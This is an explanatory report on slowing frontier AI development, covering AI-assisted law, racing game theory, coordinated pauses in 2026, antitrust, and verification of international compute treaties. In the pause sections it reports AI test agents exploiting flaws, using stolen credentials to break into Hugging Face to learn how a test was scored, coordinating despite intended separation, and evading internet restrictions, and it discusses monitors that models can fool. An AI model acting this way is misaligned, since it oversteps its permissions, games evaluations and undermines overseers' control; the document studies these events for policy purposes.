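AI can produce a usable law on a small subject. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters before learning that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates, whose rulers don't need the approval of an elected parliament, announced in 2025 that it would use AI to draft and amend its laws, and forecast that this would make the process 70% faster.

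In AI policy, models might be more useful for checking laws than for drafting them. They could search a bill for loopholes, compare its definitions with those in existing laws, or take the role of a company's lawyers trying to get around it. Such checks might have shown that the superintelligence bill could apply to models already on sale. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests drafting promises that countries could make before AI becomes very powerful, such as not using it to violate another country's sovereignty. It also suggests norms against starting an explosive acceleration of AI research without other nations' agreement. Lawyers could use AI to prepare many versions of such promises now, so that diplomats would have texts to work from in a crisis.

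But politicians and diplomats would still have to agree on a law or treaty, and drafting rarely holds up a controversial bill. American agencies usually give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed regulation, and normally have to wait another 30 days after publishing the final version. Even if AI wrote a regulation overnight, it would normally take at least two months to come into force. Those steps also give people a chance to object to a bad rule, so removing them to keep up with AI would have its own dangers.

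Checking compliance requires far more reading than people can do, so AI is well suited to it. An AI inspector could examine a company's code and computing records, report only whether the company had broken a rule, and then have its memory wiped, so that the company's secrets stayed private. The Institute for Progress considers such tools immature. The nearest working example is probably OpenAI's monitoring of its own models' reasoning, but OpenAI chooses and runs that system itself. An outside auditor would need a model that both the company and the government trusted.

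Errors would also create work for people. If an AI inspector checked a million computing jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate ones, human auditors would have about 10,000 false alarms to investigate, much as the curl maintainers have to deal with mistaken bug reports. Missing disguised research would be worse, because the government would think the company was complying.

In litigation, AI's strongest record is in sorting documents. Since 2012, American courts have accepted software that ranks documents by relevance, and better models could help a state search an AI company's internal records. AI has been less reliable at legal research. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2024) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that specialised legal research tools from two leading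 publishers gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Newer models probably do much better, but a lawyer still has to check the citations.

Faster legal research wouldn't help judges decide cases more quickly. Both sides can use AI, so a court might receive more and longer briefs. In lawsuits against AI developers, the most likely benefit is that a small public office could handle more evidence against a rich company. This could strengthen the office's case without producing a verdict much sooner.

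### Where the chips come from

Redirecting compute to security and legal work delays stronger models only if the compute comes from capability research. If a company instead used chips that had been serving customers, the world would gain some resilience but no delay. A regulator could prevent that by limiting research compute, and the auditors who enforce the compute floors would enforce this limit too.

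The queues also make it doubtful that defensive work could use a large share of a frontier company's chips. If Anthropic searched for bugs with ten times as much compute, maintainers wouldn't write ten times as many patches. Proofs, translation into safer languages and automated testing could use more compute, but people would still have to accept and install the changed code. Governments could help by paying maintainers and reviewers. Until they do, a rule requiring companies to use a quarter of their compute for security would probably slow research far more than it improved security. Someone who mainly wants delay might be happy with that, but should defend the rule as a limit on research.

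Security work can also make models more capable. Running a finished model to find flaws doesn't change its weights, but the results make excellent training material because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded or a proof is valid. A company could train its next model on millions of such examples, which would improve that model's general coding as well as its security skills. To prevent this, a regulator could forbid companies from training on the results, just as the AI Futures Project would forbid training on customers' data.

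The ability to find software flaws also helps attackers. Models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this ability, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. But a model that refused all such work would be useless to defenders. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes a compromise in which vetted professionals get the strongest models with fewer safeguards. Giving more people access helps repair more software but also raises the chance that someone misuses that access or loses a password.

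Companies have started much of this work without being told to, so a government doesn't need to direct all of it. But the Institute for Progress argues that industry has too little incentive to deal with some of AI's risks. A company gains little by securing an obscure software library that hospitals use, and it may prefer the projects that produce the best publicity. Fist and colleagues argue that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to move resources towards defence on a very large scale.

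Governments have mixed motives too, because their intelligence agencies also use software flaws to spy. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for its own use until its hacking tools leaked. The WannaCry attack then used the flaw to disrupt British hospitals in 2017. The Institute for Progress would give the NSA a role in cyber defence, alongside several civilian agencies. A civilian agency should decide which software to repair first and require prompt reporting of flaws to maintainers. Otherwise the government could use compute it had taken from AI research to collect flaws for its own attacks.

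## Pauses agreed by the companies themselves

AI companies can slow down without a law. In 2026, several of their leaders called for a slower pace, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work. But by early December no two companies had agreed to slow down together, even though companies that did so might all be better off.

### Why companies race when they would rather slow down

Suppose two equally good companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can either race or go slowly. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both is 10% if both go slowly, 20% if one races and 30% if both do. Companies moving at the same speed split the market equally, but a company that races against a slow one wins 80% of it. Their expected winnings, in billions of dollars, are:

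| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A 45, B 45 | A 16, B 64 |
| A races | A 64, B 16 | A 35, B 35 |

Each company expects to win more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and expect 35 each, when they could have expected 45 each by both going slowly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI industry. The dilemma depends on how much a head start is worth. If a company that raced alone won only 55% of the market, it would expect 44, and each company would do better to go slowly whatever the other did.

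Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends this reasoning to three companies in the takeoff period. If they race, the result is the full-speed scenario of his other papers, in which the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they instead jointly chose one research share for all three to maximise their combined value, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

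Gan measures the pressure to race by how much a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a company would accept it. Three companies acting as one would accept the delay if it lowered the hazard by 0.0025, enough to make up for earning their profits a month later. A company acting alone would require a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. Part of the difference arises because the company ignores what its rivals would lose in a catastrophe, but 0.075 of the 0.083 comes from the fear of losing the market to them.

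Gan inferred the strength of that fear rather than measuring it. He assumed that the companies would put half their compute into research and calculated how much a head start must matter to explain that choice. He found that a year's lead would have to raise a company's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. If a lead mattered half as much, the companies would put only 8% of their compute into research, and the takeoff period would last 29 months.

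Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a rule that all three follow. If one company almost stops its research, the other two only cut the share of their compute they use for research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction if all three almost stopped. Two companies would race much less hard than three, with a risk of 53%, while four would put all their compute into the race except what they use for safety research.

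In Gan's model, each company picks one pace and keeps to it. Real companies can watch each other and change pace, so a joint pause might last if each could quickly find out that another had restarted. If they couldn't, a company that suspected cheating would have a strong reason to restart first.

### The 2023 plan for a joint pause

In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way to make restraint mutual. Their plan has five steps:

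1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

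Developers would also restrict access to similar models they already sell. They can't restrict a model that people have downloaded, so participants would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private.

The plan could rest on public pressure, a contract between the developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett found the shared auditor particularly promising, because it would apply the same tests to every developer and could tell the others if one failed. A contract alone would be weaker, since a developer could break it and pay the penalty. With several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

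The plan doesn't specify which test results should trigger a pause or which models count as similar. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is harder to agree on what counts as sufficiently dangerous, especially when a particular company would lose money by pausing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

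Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Gan's arithmetic offers a reason to do so, since a company that stops alone takes the whole commercial loss and removes only part of the danger. But the change also left one fewer company with any public obligation to stop. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

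OpenAI then lost control of some of its own models. In July, it was testing how well the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model could exploit software flaws. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in a server inside the test environment, gained extra permissions and reached a machine with internet access. They worked out that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the test's solutions, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to get into its systems.

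Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. METR's investigators found in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test, rather than to copy the answers.

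The break-in, which later led to California's lawsuit, changed the argument about pausing. Most earlier plans, including the 2023 one, focused on what a model might do after release. This danger arose during testing, so delaying the research model's release would not have prevented it.

### What the employees asked for

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, they asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

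The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* reports that employees of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral also signed. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

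The signatories did not all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause, only the ability to have one later. Some of the sharpest criticism came from signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, though he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI worried about sprawling regulation, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to try voluntary measures before the government stepped in.

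The statement is good evidence that senior people at rival companies regard the race as a problem. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a limit, because signing did not commit their employers to anything.

### OpenAI stops twice

After the break-in, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards success at tasks) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

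OpenAI had another reason to slow down. On 7 August, it had concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "critical". Nolan reports that the company had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. OpenAI paused many jobs involving Astra until it could move them to more secure systems, but continued some training that already met the new security standard.

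After the pause, OpenAI required monitoring whenever it trained or tested a model at least as capable as Sol and gave that model access to tools. If the monitor raises its most serious alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the job. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning, which the monitor partly relies on, doesn't always reveal the model's real aims.

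OpenAI's rivals did not join the pause. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 11 September, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra.

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California, who had sponsored their states' frontier AI laws, called on all frontier developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework jointly, including its limits, and let third parties verify it, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. At a staff meeting a few days later, Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival companies, according to a Bloomberg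 report summarised by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person responded three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the run. The company stopped training and testing its newest models, along with any inference that let them use tools. Customers could still use ChatGPT. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned to start a new one with more work on alignment.

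OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes three changes: frontier training no longer has live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models constantly test the containment by trying to break it, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. People still need time to decide to halt a job, but the system should remove much of the delay that followed the September alarm.

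Meanwhile, OpenAI held back an improved version of Astra. The company's head of safety systems told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should have:

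1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord sets no limit on how fast the companies may improve their models. It is voluntary, with no penalties and no duty to publish the audits. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

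Better controls could still lower the risk. In Gan's model, if every company raised safety research from 5% of its compute to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would respond by racing harder. They would raise capability research to 75% of their compute, leaving nothing for customers. No real company would do that, and the model produces this result because it omits customers' payments from the companies' incentives. But Gan makes a fair point that safer development can make racing more attractive.

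### Anthropic's critics and its six-week delay

On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited its decision in February to drop the pause commitments. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The charge of inconsistency is partly fair, but a company can honestly want everyone to slow down while believing that stopping alone would achieve little.

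Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down alone after all, postponing the pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

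Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This is a much weaker version of the AI Futures Project's old-models rule, which would require a nine-month wait. Amodei presents the delay as an experiment, and it may at least show whether a company can keep its researchers from using its best model.

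### A limit measured by how well a model predicts text

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and would raise the limits over time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people should keep building smarter AI but must not lose control of it.

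Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a measure eight days earlier. Perplexity describes how uncertain a pretrained model is about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as somebody choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics.

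Loss is a useful measure because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks it is a much better guide than compute alone, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with a limit based on loss. The first is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these examples from his article:

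| Model | Loss after pretraining | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A company forbidden to go below a loss of 0.89 could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 scored higher.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. His third is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if the reward is badly designed.

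The companies' losses aren't comparable either, since each company tests its models on its own private code. An outside auditor could test every company's models on the same secret collection of text, but neither of OpenAI's essays names anyone to do this. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to cheat than loss alone, but it would give companies more to argue about, and nobody can yet reliably measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

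### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several companies agreed to delay better chatbots, customers could complain that they were paying for worse products than competition would have produced. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on roughly those grounds. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

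Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because competitors may lawfully reach the same decision separately. A signed promise to pause would be much stronger evidence. Stop the AI Race wants each company to promise to stop if everyone else does, but even that could look like an offer for the others to accept. Companies have reason to be careful, since successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

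Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, since companies can share security techniques or test results at fairly low antitrust risk, but an agreement not to train stronger models would be riskier. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

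Antitrust guidance would help, but customers could still sue. Gan notes that the Justice Department already has guidance on joint research and technical standards, under which it weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. A standard that limited research while leaving prices and sales alone would be easier to defend. Alaga and Schuett thought companies might avoid the problem by signing separate contracts with an industry body, though they stressed that they weren't antitrust experts. A court could still find that the companies had agreed with each other through that body.

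Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact, but not to other ways of slowing down. A company can pause by itself without a waiver. Congress could also impose the same limit, such as a compute floor, on all companies, which would then be obeying the law instead of making a deal.

### How much delay the pauses caused

The pauses of 2026 were short. The last column below shows how much growth in METR's time horizon the world would forgo if every developer stopped completely for the same length of time:

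| Pause | What stopped | Length | Growth forgone if everyone stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | 2 weeks | 9% |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by the newest models | 11 days | 7% |
| Anthropic, from November | Start of pretraining for the next model | At least 6 weeks | 30% |

The actual effect on the frontier was smaller, because other companies kept working and each pause allowed some work to continue. Anthropic, for example, could keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning while it waited to start the next one. According to Kaplan's own figures, reinforcement learning can raise capability a great deal without better pretraining.

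The pauses weaken the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible. OpenAI stopped important work twice within three months and kept its products running, and Anthropic delayed a model for reasons that Amodei says were unrelated to any incident. Altman and Brockman say the September pause had "a real competitive cost", though they give no figure. It may have set OpenAI back less than it seemed, because the company was so short of compute that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and it could probably use any chips that a pause freed.

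OpenAI used its pauses to fix specific weaknesses, which is worthwhile but much easier than solving alignment. It also decided for itself when the fixes were good enough, while under pressure to resume. The outside assessors it let in in November might eventually act as a check on these decisions, but they have no power to extend a pause.

No company has yet continued a pause while a rival overtook it. Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that paused for six months would probably lose its lead, and perhaps many of its customers. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January, but Amodei says it will wait longer if it needs to.

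## An international agreement and how to check it

A pause by one company, or by every American company, has to be short because others keep working. If the United States and China paused together, neither would gain on the other. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80% if both countries race. A one-year pause by both lowers it to 27%, barely below the 29% from a pause by the leader alone. But the leader can't safely pause alone for much more than a year, and a two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger in both. Without that assumption, a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

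Neither government would stop for two years on the other's promise alone, so an agreement needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Two groups have published full designs, which differ sharply over when to stop.

### A draft treaty that stops at 10²⁴ operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

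- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training.
- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model freely.

The ban's threshold is one hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. It would have covered DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies could still run their existing models and build specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

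Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 would take two weeks to reach 10²² operations but about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore own useful machines without being able to train a banned model on them in a reasonable time.

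The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the checks easier to evade, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would use export controls and sanctions to press other countries to join, and could act to disrupt a dangerous project. The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had succeeded for several years in a row, experts agreed that the methods worked, and governments had set up a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. MIRI thinks this could take decades.

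### Plan A and its later pause

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would let AI become much stronger before pausing development. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let development continue until 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and then pause it for five years. Several projects stay near the frontier, so no single one controls the best AI, and they publish their research. According to Gan's summary of the checks, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited data centres.

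| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When capability stops rising | When the treaty takes effect | 2035, six years after the agreement |
| Strongest AI at that point | Too weak to automate AI research | As good as top human experts |
| Length of the stop | Until conditions are met, possibly decades | Five years |
| Research on better AI | Restricted | Published |

Plan A would give safety researchers five years with AI assistants as good as the best human experts. If AI fully automates coding around 2029, the plan would also stretch the takeoff period from perhaps 18 months at full speed to about six years.

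MIRI wants to stop sooner because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability. Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI will solve alignment for its developers, because a weak system may not be able to and one that is strong enough may already be misaligned. Once a model can do AI research by itself, inspectors have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one.

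Plan A calls for publishing AI research, which lets each country see how far the other has got, so a secret discovery gives less of a lead. But publication also gives every improvement to countries outside the agreement and to anybody with hidden chips. MIRI would rather nobody made these improvements, which would make its treaty easier to enforce, though governments would probably accept Plan A more readily because they would give up much less in the first six years.

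### Counting chips

Both plans start with chips because few factories can make them, and those factories rely on even fewer suppliers for lithography machines and fast memory. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a monitored data centre.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Governments would compare sales records with owners' declarations, look for unexplained electricity use, protect whistleblowers and send inspectors to suspicious sites. Smuggled chips leave few records. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but that chips are spreading. Even if 99% of the world's chips were in monitored buildings, the remaining 1% might be enough for a dangerous training run.

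Barnett proposes that new chips report their own location and stop working if somebody disables the reporting. He also wants governments to discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from a large data centre instead.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, whereas a finished model can run on small separate groups. Inspectors could therefore measure the traffic between groups or limit the connections between them. They could also ask the owner to repeat a randomly chosen piece of work and compare the result with the original record.

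Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. The model produces its attempts at a task by ordinary inference, and training happens only when the developer uses the results to adjust the weights. Inspectors who saw a data centre generating millions of answers would need to know whether customers had asked for them.

According to Barnett, devices that could make these checks automatically can't yet withstand tampering by a state. MIRI would therefore begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. If neither country trusted the inspectors' methods, both could switch off their chips and let each other confirm it. A shutdown would be much easier to verify, but it would take away the AI services that the draft treaty is meant to preserve.

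### Hidden sites and secret research teams

A hidden data centre could break the draft treaty without being very large. At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in just over three weeks. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which could easily pass for the power use of an ordinary factory. The same chips would take more than six years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would therefore have a much better chance of finding a secret frontier project than a minor breach, as long as frontier models still need that much compute.

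Military sites are a particular problem because a government may refuse to let inspectors in even if it has nothing to hide. Satellite images and records of power equipment can help without anyone entering. The United States and the Soviet Union did accept intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. But inspectors monitoring AI chips might learn valuable secrets or get a chance to steal weights, while counting missiles reveals little about how to build a better one.

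People are easier to track in that few of them have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate the number at thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview these researchers regularly, and foreign intelligence agencies might notice if many of the best ones suddenly stopped publishing. Interviews will become less useful as AI does more of the research, because a secret team would need fewer people. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

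### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make an agreement much harder or impossible before governments decide they want one. They include chip smuggling, lobbying by AI companies and a war between the United States and China. Some of the developments are reversible, but better algorithms are not, because people can't forget a published discovery.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary enormously. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model now takes 10²⁶ operations to train. If research continued, developers could train an equally capable one within MIRI's limits after this many years:

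| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Years until 10²² operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At the slowest rate, governments would have several years to adjust the limits, but at the fastest, a treaty that limited only compute would fail in little more than a year. Lowering the thresholds would help for a while, but inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would work and think it would be wrong even if it did. This problem is the best argument for restricting research, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

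Distributed training could cause trouble sooner, because it lets developers combine many small clusters, each legal, into one large training run. Inspectors could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or look for unusual internet traffic, but frontier companies keep publishing ways to make distributed training more efficient.

Governments also can't undo the training of a dangerous model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training creates copies on many machines as well as saved earlier versions, and a developer could hide one before inspectors arrived. A country that deleted every copy couldn't prove it, so its rival would have to assume that one survived. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor inference as well, even on small clusters, because a model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training may run on just a few.

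This is a serious difficulty for Plan A, which pauses only after several projects have trained expert-level systems. It may now be a difficulty for MIRI too. Barnett treats a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, and METR's finding that AI probably accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that some existing models are close to meeting that definition. A treaty signed in 2027 might therefore have to restrict what people do with models they already have.

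Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Taken alone, that reasoning would justify almost any restriction at any date, but the measures he recommends are modest. Governments would track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, fund better monitoring devices, and require companies to report their models' capabilities. A government that took these steps and later decided against a pause would have lost little.

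### Why the time to respond shrinks

Even if nobody cheats, a pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Gan imagines that both countries stop at the start of the takeoff period, when the follower is six months behind, but keep installing chips. A follower that secretly restarted on the first day would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If it waited a year, it would have more chips and need only 8.6 months, and after two years it would need 5.7. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart within that time.

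Gan gives each outcome a value for each country. Joint restraint is worth 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. If the leader catches the follower in time, it restarts and both end up in the open race. With p as the chance of being caught in time, the follower has no reason to cheat if:

2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This holds once p reaches about 32%, so inspectors don't need to catch every cheat, though at 32% more than two thirds of attempts would succeed. As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors have to search harder to keep the same chance of catching a cheat. But joint restraint is worth only 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, monitoring costs more than 1.5 once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month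 18.9.

His other cases show how much the date depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
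| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring helps more, and the figure of month 31.8 partly reflects the example's assumption that the pause would end after 36 months anyway. For a longer pause, the same equations give about month 37, or about month 42 when cheaper monitoring is combined with matched safety research.

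Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. In Gan's model, a follower that cheated at the end of that period would need only about a month to catch up, and if the countries were equal, either could gain a decisive lead in about 16 days. For equals to keep cooperating for the full 60 months, monitoring would have to cost about a thirteenth of what Gan assumes, and each country would have to be able to restart almost immediately. The equal case may be more relevant, because Plan A predicts several projects near the front.

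This doesn't prove that Plan A would fail. Gan invented the values of the outcomes and the price of monitoring, and he assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is valuable in itself. His pause also starts at a much lower capability level than Plan A's. By 2035, inspectors would have had six years to improve their methods, and monitoring might well be far cheaper. Most importantly, the time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing. Negotiators who wanted a five-year pause could limit new chips as well as training, so that the time to respond would shrink more slowly or not at all.

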